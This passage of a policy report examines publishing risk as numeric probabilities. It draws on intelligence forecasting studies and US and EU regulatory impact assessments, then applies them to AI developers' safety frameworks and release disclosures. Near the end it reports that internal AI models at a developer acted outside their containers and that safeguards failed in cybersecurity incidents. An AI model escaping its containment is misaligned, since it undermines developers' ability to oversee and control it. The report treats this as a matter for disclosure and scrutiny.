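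However, finished analysis is not always cautious. Friedman summarises two smaller American studies. In one, Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates and found that they were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. In the other, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner scored 99 forecasts by US analysts and found them overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. The Canadian division may simply have been unusually good.

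Regulators therefore have no standard correction to apply to a developer's probabilities. Friedman advises officials to treat things they consider unlikely as closer to 40% than to 10%, which is reasonable for questions like his, where a large share of the statements were true. It would be absurd to apply that advice to the chance that a release causes a pandemic. The correction has to come from the developer's own record on similar questions, and hardly any developer has published such a record.

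The evidence suggests that quick individual opinions are the judgements to trust least. Anthropic's staff survey collected opinions of this kind, so it was much more like Friedman's survey than a finished Canadian report.

### What rounding throws away

Suppose an analyst can reliably tell a 58% chance from a 78% chance. Both count as "likely" under the American directive, so a reader who knows the definition would probably assume something near the middle, 67.5%. For well-calibrated forecasts, replacing a probability *p* with a rounded value *r* raises the expected Brier score by exactly

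(*p* − *r*)².

The increases here are about 0.009 and 0.011, which makes the average score roughly 5% worse, because the word left out some of what the analyst knew.

In *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to the coarser categories that everyday expressions and official scales provide. Accuracy consistently fell, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information. This is strong evidence against the view that precise probabilities about world politics are always spurious.

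Precise probabilities may not be worth having from everyone. The tournament attracted volunteers who wanted to forecast and could see their scores. When officials at the defence colleges gave statements probabilities of 80%, 90% and 95%, the statements were true 55%, 57% and 62% of the time respectively, so putting them all into one category would have lost very little information.

The Brier score also understates the harm from rounding in the range that matters most for releases. If a developer rounds probabilities of 1% and 5% to 3%, the expected score rises by only 0.0004 in each case. But with a ceiling of 2%, rounding would block the 1% release, which should go ahead, and make the 5% release look closer to the limit than it is. When a decision is based on small probabilities, how precise they need to be depends on the ceiling, and a general-purpose scale of seven words was not designed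 around any ceiling.

### Whether numbers change decisions

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the risks assessed in either words or numbers. People who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering more information first.

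The experiments are good evidence against a common fear among opponents of numbers, that a precise figure would give leaders a false sense of certainty and make them reckless. If the result carries over to AI companies, executives who see a probability may be more willing to delay a release for another round of tests. In the earlier example of publishing a model's weights, two months of testing more than doubled the expected gain.

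The scenarios had no correct answer, so the study could show that numbers made people more cautious, but not that their choices were better. Caution can be a mistake, because some risky actions are worth taking and further information can arrive too late.

The same study found that using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, particularly those who were least accurate. Friedman's later survey contains only a hint of this effect. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. He concludes that the choice between words and numbers made no meaningful difference to the biases he measured. Numbers seem to help people read estimates more reliably than they help people make them.

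### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. This time they used numbers, and the probabilities that reached President Obama ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. He found the discussion confusing and treated the odds as roughly 50-50. He ordered the raid, and bin Laden was there.

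In 2011 the numbers let the president see his advisers' disagreement before he had to decide, and he could ask each of them for reasons. People sometimes cite this as a case in which numbers failed, but the range was about as wide as the one Kent discovered in 1951, when his colleagues' figures ran from 20% to 80%. Two words had hidden that earlier disagreement until after publication.

He had no way to combine the answers. Someone who has no reason to trust one adviser over another can average them. If four advisers say 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% (invented figures within the real range), the average is about 69%. Calling this a coin toss ignores most of what the advisers know. If two of them relied on the same analysis, their answers should count for less than two independent ones, but the result is still unlikely to be exactly 50%.

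The difference between 50% and 69% mattered only if the probability Obama needed to justify the raid lay between them. If the raid was worth its risks at anything above 40%, both estimates justified it, and he could have ended the argument about probabilities early. If he needed 60%, only the higher estimate did. The advisers could have spent their time discussing that threshold instead, since they had given probabilities to compare with it rather than just a general sense of unease.

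The outcome is weak evidence of whose forecast was better. When an event happens, a forecast of 95% has a squared error of 0.0025 and one of 40% has a squared error of 0.36, but the person who said 40% may have weighed the evidence better and been unlucky. Only a long series of forecasts from the same advisers could settle that.

There is almost no evidence on whether using numbers improves actual decisions. The experiments on words and numbers measure what readers think a phrase means, and the studies of accuracy score forecasts without examining the decisions that follow. The decision experiments use imaginary cases. None of this research compares real government decisions made using numbers with similar ones made using words. A fair test would need many comparable decisions, a way to randomly assign words or numbers to each, and an agreed measure of success. National security rarely offers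 any of these.

The effect on any single decision is also likely to be small, because a better probability estimate changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold. With a ceiling of 2%, correcting an estimate from 1.5% to 3% stops the release, but correcting it from 0.5% to 1% changes nothing. Most corrections will not cross the threshold, so the value of numbers has to come from the few that do.

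### Judging one's own product

Intelligence analysts assess other people's armies and weapons. ODNI requires them to stay independent of political considerations, and someone else makes the decisions that their judgements inform. An AI developer's executives, by contrast, decide whether to release a model that their own company built and wants to sell. The officials in Friedman's survey were badly overconfident even about questions in which they had no stake. A financial interest in the answer could make experts more overconfident, or it could lead them to choose their words to persuade.

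Someone who reads "very low" in a risk report also can't ask the company what odds it had in mind. By contrast, a senior official could ask Kent informally, and that was how Kent learned what his colleagues meant. Any ambiguity in a published risk report remains, so the experiments on how strangers interpret words apply to release documents at least as well as to intelligence reports.

The evidence on accuracy applies less well to release decisions because it concerns much more common events. An agency can learn within months whether a government fell or a ceasefire held, and most of its forecasts lie between 5% and 95%. Nobody has shown that analysts can distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-100,000 chance, and no feasible number of past forecasts could show it directly. The intelligence record is still a reasonable guide for the narrower questions inside a release decision, such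 as how soon outsiders will get around a filter.

On those questions a developer even has some advantages. It can run experiments on its own model, which no analyst can do with a foreign leader, and it releases new models often enough to collect feedback quickly. It also has more influence over the result. If staff forecast a 30% chance that a filter will fail and then repair it, the forecast was useful even if the filter never fails. Whoever scores the forecast later needs to know about the repair.

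Using numbers doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their own accuracy, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. Every group of officials he surveyed said feedback on their accuracy was new to them, though it took him about 20 minutes per group to produce.

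## What regulators learned from forecasting the effects of rules

In 1981 President Reagan ordered American agencies that write safety and environmental rules to compare the costs and benefits of each major new rule before adopting it, and later presidents kept the requirement. The agencies must publish their forecasts of what a rule will do in a regulatory impact assessment, which is called a "regulatory impact analysis" in the United States. This requirement is the closest existing equivalent to requiring AI developers to publish forecasts before a release.

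The parallel isn't exact, because a regulator forecasts the effects of restricting other people's products, while a developer would forecast the harm from its own. But the regulator usually wants to issue the rule and the developer usually wants to release the model, so both have a stake in what the forecast shows.

There is reasonable evidence from impact assessments that a duty to publish forecasts leads regulators to produce more numbers. There is little evidence that it makes those numbers more accurate, and there are only a few well-documented cases in which it improved decisions.

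### How an impact assessment works

The agency first explains what problem the rule would solve and predicts what would happen without the rule (the baseline). It then estimates how the rule and some alternatives would change that outcome, puts a money value on the changes where it can, and subtracts the costs from the benefits.

Suppose a rule would make 100 factories install filters at $200,000 a year each, and the filters would prevent five deaths a year. If the agency values each prevented death at $8 million, the annual benefits are $40 million, the costs are $20 million and the net benefit is $20 million. If half the factories were going to install filters anyway, the rule would cause only half of these costs and benefits, and the net benefit would be $10 million. This baseline, what the factories would do without the rule, has the same role as rivals' models in a calculation of marginal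 risk.

The agency also has to compare effects that happen at different times. A benefit of $1 billion in 20 years is worth about $550 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but only about $260 million at 7%. A rule that costs $400 million now and produces that benefit would therefore pass a cost-benefit test at 3% but not at 7%.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, tells agencies how to do all this in Circular A-4. The 2003 version added a requirement for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's benefits or costs exceed $1 billion a year. *The Challenges of Improving the Economic Analysis of Pending Regulations* (Fraas and Lutter, 2010) explains that this means combining probability distributions for the important inputs, much as Righetti did for bioterrorism.

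Without this step, nobody can tell where a published estimate lies within the range of likely outcomes, because cautious assumptions compound. Suppose an analyst multiplies three uncertain factors and gives each a value that has a 10% chance of being too low. If the factors are independent, equally uncertain and lognormally distributed, the true product has about a 1% chance of exceeding the estimate, so the estimate is much more cautious than any of the three values used to calculate it.

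OMB replaced the 2003 circular in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025. In February 2025, OMB withdrew it and went back to the 2003 text, as Susan Dudley of George Washington University recounts. The requirement for probabilistic analysis of the largest rules is therefore in force again. OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026) still relies on Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that requires the analyses.

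That order doesn't by itself give outsiders a right to sue over a poor analysis. The president's staff enforce it, and a new president can change what it requires. An AI disclosure law could make the duty harder to remove.

### How often agencies gave a range

Researchers usually measure compliance with a scorecard of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an analysis gives a range for total benefits. In *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, Hahn and Dudley scored 74 analyses that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote between 1982 and 1999. Andrea Renda used a similar approach for 70 assessments that the European Commission had completed by June 2005. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?*, Hahn and Tetlock (2008) compared the two sets of results.

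| The analysis gave | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A best estimate of total costs | 65% | 19% |
| A range for total costs | 34% | 13% |
| A best estimate of total benefits | 22% | 13% |
| A range for total benefits | 26% | 3% |
| A best estimate of net benefits | 12% | 13% |
| A range for net benefits | 20% | 4% |

The scorers used different standards, so small differences between their results mean little. But on both sides of the Atlantic, at least four in five analyses gave no range for the number that matters most to the decision.

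The duty did produce some numbers. All 74 of the American analyses put a money value on at least some costs, and about half did so for at least some benefits. Quantitative estimates are rare across all published federal rules, including the many minor ones. But major rules also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the duty.

Missing evidence explains only part of the gap. Of the 39 analyses that valued at least some costs and some benefits, 16 did not calculate net benefits. In two other analyses, the EPA estimated how many lives its rule would save but did not value any of the benefits, although economists have extensively studied the value of preventing a death. Hahn and Dudley suggest that agency officials have little incentive to do better because they get credit for issuing rules, not for studying them.

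The analyses didn't become more complete with practice either. The average American analysis included 30.0 of the 76 scorecard items through 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. In Europe, the share of assessments that quantified at least some costs or benefits fell every year from 2003 to 2005.

A nine-member team rated the analyses behind major rules that agencies proposed in 2008. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008* reports that their average quality was somewhat better than earlier scorecards had found, but still not high. The Mercatus Center (2012), a market-oriented research group, gave the analyses from 2008 to 2010 an average of 28 points out of 60.

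OMB's specific instructions worked when they were easy to follow. Fraas and Lutter examined 13 EPA analyses of very large rules from 2005 to 2009, after the 2003 circular took effect. Eleven used both of the discount rates that OMB required, which an agency can do by rerunning a spreadsheet. Only two showed how costs and benefits would develop year by year. Most did not quantify uncertainty about costs or about people's exposure to pollution. The number that quantified no uncertainty at all was the same as the number that quantified it for costs, exposure and health effects together.

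This sample probably makes the agencies look better than they are, because Fraas and Lutter looked only at rules that had estimates of both costs and benefits. They also had to drop one rule, with estimated costs of $7.3 billion a year, because it had no impact analysis.

The two best analyses were for drinking water rules, for which Congress had written detailed requirements for risk and cost analysis into law. Two rules are too few to show that a statute works better than guidance, and drinking water may be an easier subject to analyze. But if the law did make the difference, an AI disclosure law would need to list the forecasts it requires, since a general request for "uncertainty" lets the agency decide how much work to do.

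A serious weakness of scorecards is that they record whether a number is present without assessing its quality. The EPA's analysis of its ozone standard scored very well, but critics attacked its unsupported cost estimates and pointed out that it ignored the benefit of ozone blocking some ultraviolet light. A regulator who graded AI developers only on whether they had filled in every box could also give a high score to a flawed analysis.

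### What experts said about fine particles

The EPA has tried to put probabilities on a disputed scientific question in its work on fine particles in the air. Its air rules account for most of the estimated costs and benefits of all federal regulation, so errors in this work have large consequences.

In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, urged the EPA to analyse several sources of uncertainty together when estimating the health benefits of air pollution rules. The EPA could already run simulations using the standard errors from published studies. But those errors reflect only chance variation in sampling, not the possibility that researchers measured people's exposure badly or blamed particles for deaths that had another cause.

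The agency therefore asked a group of experts to estimate how particles affect the death rate. It then showed the benefits that each expert's estimate implied, alongside the simulations based on standard errors.

Expert estimates can show that a decision is riskier than the best study alone suggests. In an invented example, the study implies that a rule would prevent between 4,000 and 6,000 deaths a year, while four experts estimate 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 12,000. At $8 million per death prevented, the benefits are $32–48 billion based on the study and $16–96 billion based on the experts' estimates. If the rule costs $30 billion, its benefits exceed its cost throughout the study's range but not on the lowest expert estimate.

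Combining the four separate answers into one probability distribution requires deciding how much weight each expert deserves, and the EPA left that decision to the reader. Fraas and Lutter rated the method satisfactory for the link between pollution and deaths, but said the rating reflected effort more than adequacy. They also thought the air office's push to improve its uncertainty analysis had since lost momentum.

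OMB's reported ranges for three air rules in the sample, in billions of 2001 dollars a year, show when this kind of work can matter.

| Rule | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution that crosses state lines (2005) | 11.9–151.8 | 1.7–1.9 |
| Fine particle standard (2006) | 3.8–39.9 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Ozone standard (2008) | 1.6–14.9 | 6.7–7.7 |

The first two rules pass at every point in their ranges, so narrowing those ranges would not have changed the verdict, even though the top of each is more than ten times the bottom. For ozone, the costs fall in the middle of the range for benefits, so the verdict depends on how likely the values in that range are.

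A range alone doesn't show whether a rule's average benefit exceeds its average cost. If every value between $1.6 billion and $14.9 billion is equally likely, the average benefit is about $8.3 billion, which is more than the average cost of $7.2 billion. If those figures are instead the ends of a 90% interval from a lognormal distribution, the average benefit is only about $6.1 billion, which is less than the average cost. Readers would have the same problem if an AI developer published a range for the added risk of a release without saying what the ends of the range mean.

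Even a perfect distribution could not have settled the ozone or fine particle standard because, as Hahn and Dudley note, the law doesn't let the EPA choose national air quality standards by their net benefits. The agency had to prepare a cost-benefit analysis anyway.

### Forecast costs and actual costs

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the cost forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of the rules' actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

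At the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, forecasts of total cost came out too high mainly because the agencies had misjudged how much the rules would achieve. Their forecasts of cost per unit of pollution were often accurate, and when wrong, they were too high about as often as too low.

In the filter example, the agency expected 100 factories to pay $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million. If only 60 factories comply, the total is $12 million, so the forecast was $8 million too high even though the agency got the price of a filter right. But the rule also prevents only three deaths instead of five. OSHA's rule on coke ovens also cost industry much less than expected, mainly because many plants did not fully comply.

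In a 1999 working paper on 25 of these rules, Harrington and colleagues give other reasons for the errors. One is that technology improves in ways that agencies don't predict. Before the sulphur dioxide limits of the 1990s, analysts assumed that scrubbers (devices that clean the gas from power station chimneys) would run about 85% of the time and remove 80–85% of the sulphur dioxide while running. Both figures turned out to be around 95%, so scrubbers caught about 90% of the sulphur dioxide overall, compared with the 70% or so that the analysts' assumptions implied.

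People also change their behaviour once a rule exists. When the government considered a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, officials estimated that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers found ways to reduce the contamination and had to destroy only three cows.

Agencies may prefer to estimate a rule's maximum cost instead of making a best guess, because they have to show a court that industry can afford the rule. Companies also tend to complain only when an agency underestimates their costs, so the agency doesn't hear about its overestimates.

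Harrington and colleagues counted a forecast as accurate if the actual figure was within its stated error bounds or within 25% of a single estimate. This is generous by the standards of most forecasting, but reasonable because the true cost is hard to measure. Even years later, an analyst has to guess what would have happened without the rule.

Forecasts of unit costs showed no sign of improvement after 1981, when the White House began to review rules more closely. Forecasts of how much pollution the rules would prevent may have improved. Four out of five were too high before the change, compared with five out of 13 afterwards. With so few rules, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

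Later reviews found less bias. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarises 34 comparisons between forecasts and outcomes, covering 24 rules. The comparisons suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, 10 of the 22 forecasts of benefits were at least 25% too high, six were roughly accurate and six were too low.

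An average can hide very large errors. The EPA required fuel companies to use more biofuel or buy credits instead. In 2013 and 2014, the price of those credits exceeded the agency's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. Speculation probably explains some of the gap, and the price is an upper limit on the true cost. But the agency had also failed to allow for delays in developing advanced biofuels or for uncertainty about oil prices. Another EPA rule, for paper mills, cut chloroform almost exactly as forecast, cut some other pollutants by about half as much as forecast, and had no significant effect on soot and dust.

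These results can't be turned into a general error rate, because researchers have checked few rules and did not choose them at random. Eight of the 25 rules in the working paper used market incentives such as tradable permits, which are rare in American regulation but popular with economists and easier to study. Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, looked for retrospective analyses that could show whether past federal rules had been worth having, and found suitable ones for only five rules, all from the agency responsible for road safety.

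Agencies have little reason to study whether their forecasts were right. A retrospective study costs money and may embarrass the people who pay for it. The duty to publish a forecast also ends when the rule takes effect, before anyone can compare the forecast with the results.

### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

Since 1970, American law has also required federal agencies to write environmental impact statements, which describe the environmental effects of major projects such as dams and power plants, before approving them. An audit published in 1987 compared 239 forecasts from 29 statements with what happened. Few of the forecasts were clearly wrong, and the auditors found even fewer effects that nobody had anticipated.

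Nearly 60% of the forecasts counted as accurate, but only 30% were unambiguously close to the outcome. The auditors rated almost as many accurate mainly because they were so vague. For example, a forecast that a dam will have "some effect" on fish is correct whether the dam kills 1% of them or 90%.

A developer can earn the same kind of credit by using a word like "uncommon" in a release document. Scoring only precise forecasts would prevent this, but it would also penalize developers for being precise unless every important forecast had to be.

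Opponents of a project can sue over an inadequate impact statement, which gives agencies a strong reason to take the duty seriously, but also to write defensively. Karkkainen argues in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that agencies protect themselves by producing long, costly and uninformative documents. A lawyer can attack an omission more easily than a vague sentence, so the safest document mentions everything and commits the agency to very little.

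### Correcting forecasts with past errors

Harrington and colleagues point out that forecasts for public construction projects tend to err in the opposite direction from forecasts for regulation. Rail planners in eight American cities grossly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. Federal subsidies favoured expensive rail projects over buses, so optimistic forecasts helped the cities get money.

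Underestimates can also arise without dishonesty. A planner who picks the design with the lowest estimated cost is more likely to pick one whose cost has been underestimated. An AI developer that selects models for release by their estimated risk faces the same problem. Suppose ten models each have a true risk of 2%, and the developer's estimates are scattered between 1% and 3%. If it releases only the models with estimates below 2%, it underestimates the risk of every model it releases, even though its estimates for all ten are right on average.

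Britain's Treasury tells government departments to correct for optimism. Officials look at how far similar projects have exceeded their budgets and raise the new estimate to match. They can reduce this increase if they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns.

Suppose five similar projects exceeded their budgets by 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The average overrun is 30%, so if planners estimate that a new project will cost £100 million, its expected cost should be £130 million. A department that wants an 80% chance of staying within budget should set aside £140 million, because four of the five projects overran by 40% or less.

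This method requires only a record of comparable forecasts and outcomes, not a theory of why people are optimistic. If a developer's filter repairs have taken, on average, three times as long as it predicted, it should triple its next prediction. Planners may lower their first estimates to offset the uplift, so someone has to keep updating the record.

The size and even the direction of the correction depend on the type of forecast, as they did for intelligence analysts. Adding 30% to regulators' cost estimates would have made many of them worse, because half of the totals that Harrington and colleagues checked were already too high.

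### Whether the analyses changed the rules

Lead in petrol is the best-known case in which an impact analysis seems to have changed a decision. The Reagan administration took office planning to scrap a rule that would have made refiners remove lead faster. An early analysis found that the benefits greatly outweighed the costs, so the EPA quickly did a more detailed one.

The detailed analysis valued lower blood pressure in adults at more than $18 billion over four years. It added almost $2 billion for children's health, about $3 billion for car maintenance and about $0.6 billion for cleaner exhaust. Costs were less than $2 billion, so the benefits were more than twice the costs even without counting blood pressure. The government adopted a much stricter rule than the one it had inherited. Analysts also estimated that letting refiners save credits for early reductions would cut costs by another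 $200 million.

Hahn and Tetlock quote the official who oversaw the rule's review, who said the analysis had "persuaded everyone" that lead was far more harmful than they had thought. He had reason to praise his office's work, but the reversal is hard to explain if the analysis didn't persuade people.

Cases like this appear to be the exception. In their 2008 review, Hahn and Tetlock call the relationship between analysis and policy decisions "tenuous". They found little compelling evidence of a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out. Every major rule is supposed to have an analysis, so researchers have no comparison group of similar rules without one.

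Governments sometimes go ahead with a rule even after publishing estimates that its costs exceed its benefits. Hahn and Tetlock looked at 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 for which agencies had valued a substantial part of the costs and benefits. By the agencies' own figures, 14 probably failed a cost-benefit test, and their costs exceeded their benefits by about $2.8 billion a year. Some of these rules may have had benefits that nobody could value, and Congress may have required others.

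Rules often change while agencies are preparing them. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, all of which had changed in ways that reduced their cost. This is weaker evidence for the influence of analysis than it seems, because industry lobbying and new data can also make rules cheaper. Crediting the forecasts would require tracing a particular change to a particular number, as in the case of lead.

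Critics also object that cost-benefit analysis is biased against regulation, because analysts can add up compliance costs more easily than they can value lives, as Shapiro reports in *Politics and Regulatory Policy Analysis*. In decisions about AI models, the same bias could favour release. A developer can estimate its revenue and its customers' savings fairly well, but it has much less evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. If it had to publish only what it could measure, it would report the benefits but leave out the largest potential harm.

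### Who checks the forecasts

An American agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB. In 2006 OMB reviewed 600 rules, taking 56 days on average. It accepted 69% with changes and 27% unchanged, and the rest were withdrawn or improperly submitted. These figures don't show how many of the changes were improvements or how many concerned the forecasts.

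Researchers have found that analyses were more thorough when they spent longer under review. Reviewers may have caused some of this, but large and controversial rules probably get both longer reviews and more careful analysis from the start. Fraas and Lutter attribute part of the high compliance on discount rates to review, since an agency can easily add a second rate when OMB asks. An agency can't add a missing probability distribution that late without redoing much of its work.

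OIRA checks the quality of an analysis and also helps make sure that rules fit the president's priorities. This gives it the power to delay a rule, which an academic reviewer doesn't have. It also means that a weak analysis may get through if the White House wants the rule, while a good one may face tough questions if the White House doesn't want it.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has the narrower job of reviewing draft impact assessments. It publishes its opinions, so outsiders can see what it objected to. A draft that receives a negative opinion normally goes back for more work. But the board is part of the Commission, whose political leaders can still go ahead despite a negative opinion.

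Regulated companies also act as a check on cost forecasts. A company that expects to pay $50 million under a rule has reason to object if the agency forecasts $5 million, and it can use its accounts to prove its point. But the people an AI-assisted attack might harm don't know that they are the ones at risk, and they can't see the developer's test results. Any outside reviewer of a release forecast would therefore have to look for underestimates of harm without much help from the public.

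## How a duty to publish probabilities would change what developers report

As of late 2026, no publicly known rule requires an AI developer to publish the probability that its model will cause a catastrophe. But several rules already require developers to write about catastrophic risk, and a legislator could build on those to add such a duty. Developers would then adapt what they write, as regulators and dam builders did.

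### What the rules require now

The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. The clause, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), bases these tiers on a model's capabilities and makes "risk estimates" optional. Another part of the Code requires signatories to estimate each risk's probability and severity, but they can do so in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers.

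Signatories also have to estimate when they will reach a higher tier. They can give a range of dates or a full probability distribution, such as a 25% chance by June and a 60% chance by December. Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a forecast that outsiders could score, but the detailed reports go to the EU's AI Office and the public sees summaries at most.

A number in a tier is not necessarily a probability of harm. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows developers how they might meet the Code, one tier begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking problems that take an expert eight hours. The 50% describes the model's performance, so a developer could report it precisely without saying how likely a damaging attack is.

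California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, but neither law requires them to publish probabilities.

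A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask for probabilities.

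Companies' policies allow numbers but rarely use them to describe risk. Google DeepMind defines one biological threshold by the "additional expected harm" a model would cause, but gives no figure for the probability or size of that harm. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its risk reports "quantify risk", but the policy itself requires only reasoning and conclusions about each threat and the overall risk.

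| Rule | Status of a probability of harm |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Estimate required, but words are enough |
| California's SB 53 | Absent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Absent |
| Voluntary US framework | Not public |
| Companies' own policies | Permitted, rarely given |

### How specific the frameworks are

In December 2025, SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%.

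All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and many said only that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development. SaferAI concluded that readers could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is very hard to violate.

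The exact percentages deserve less weight than the gaps. SaferAI helped write the standard it applied, the scoring involved judgement, and the criteria measured whether a commitment was present, not its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the finding about risk tolerance is easy to check by looking for a measurable limit in each framework.

### Choosing words to persuade

Vague wording can come from honest uncertainty, but it also helps people who want to persuade. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, by Thaler, Toma and Wang, separated the two motives in a randomised experiment with 145 academic social scientists. The experts told policymakers how well real policy programmes had worked, choosing either a number, such as "3 percentage point increase", or a phrase, such as "moderate effect". The researchers rewarded them either for conveying the result accurately or for convincing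 policymakers that the effect was large.

Experts chose words over numbers 12.5% of the time when they were paid for accuracy and 41% of the time when they were paid to persuade. The effects they conveyed were 49% larger when they used words, and the policymakers believed them. Experts who gave numbers were usually truthful. Thaler and colleagues think this is because people dislike lying outright, and words let them exaggerate without feeling that they have lied.

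A duty to give numbers would remove that option, which is probably the best argument for such a duty. But the experts in the study had the correct figure, so giving a wrong number would have been a lie. No correct figure exists for the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe. An executive who thinks the risk could be anywhere between 0.01% and 1% can publish 0.01% with a fairly clear conscience.

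The duty would therefore work best for forecasts that are close to measurable facts, such as how long a filter repair will take. For the rest, developers should have to publish the whole range along with their best estimate. Thaler and colleagues recommend putting numbers beside words rather than in place of them.

### Written estimates in court

Company lawyers have a good reason to dislike written risk estimates. In 1973 an engineer at General Motors calculated that deaths from fuel fires cost $2.40 per car on the road, by multiplying 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and dividing by 41 million cars. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had heard about his memo ordered the company to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned in one crash. A judge later reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

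The economist Kip Viscusi tested whether juries are harsher on companies that do cost-benefit analyses. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), he gave several hundred mock jurors cases in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement. Jurors tended to punish the company more heavily if it had done a cost-benefit analysis. They also awarded more when the company had placed a higher value on each life, although a higher value should make a company more careful. Viscusi suggested that jurors used the value as a starting point for calculating the award.

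This is worrying because the law of negligence often requires the same comparison. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is at fault if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. A company that writes down this calculation may still look cold-blooded to the people judging it.

Mock jurors read short summaries and have nothing at stake, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain. The experiments also compared companies that did an analysis with companies that did not. If every developer had to publish an analysis, doing one would no longer make any of them look unusually callous. A company could still be hurt after a disaster if it had published a very low probability or ignored a high one.

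Leaving numbers out of official documents does not protect a company from lawsuits either. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. No law had required those warnings. A cautious lawyer would probably conclude that executives should say less in public. A duty to publish would at least prevent companies from going completely silent.

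Disclosure can also bring a company unwelcome scrutiny without a lawsuit. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July, Casar wrote to the company on 10 August, received a reply two weeks later and called it "insufficient" on 2 September. His requests included the logs and a count of how often internal models had acted outside their containers, which are reasonable things for a member of Congress to ask for. But a company that discloses nothing gives him much less to ask about, and The Next Web reports that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Voluntary disclosure penalises honesty if only honest companies face questions. A duty that covers all developers would spread the scrutiny among them.

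### Changing what counts

Even if a company can't choose a convenient probability to report, it may still be able to choose which event to forecast in a way that suits it. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 prints the old and new versions side by side.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | "Significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
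| Scale of the potential harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version describes a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said the revision more closely tracks the threat it worries about. Its system card called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier arguments that particular models fell below the threshold would hold under either wording. This explanation has some merit, because "significantly help" is very loose, and a tool that merely saves experts time on their reading might qualify.

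In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic has weakened its policy. He also doubts that a shortage of top specialists is the only barrier that matters. He is right that the model now has to do more, but the threshold is not strictly harder to reach, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

The change mattered about two weeks later, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Its system card concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, though this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. The card also said that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", which sounds very much like significant help. According to The Next Web, the August risk report said that Anthropic's models may give relevant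 threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

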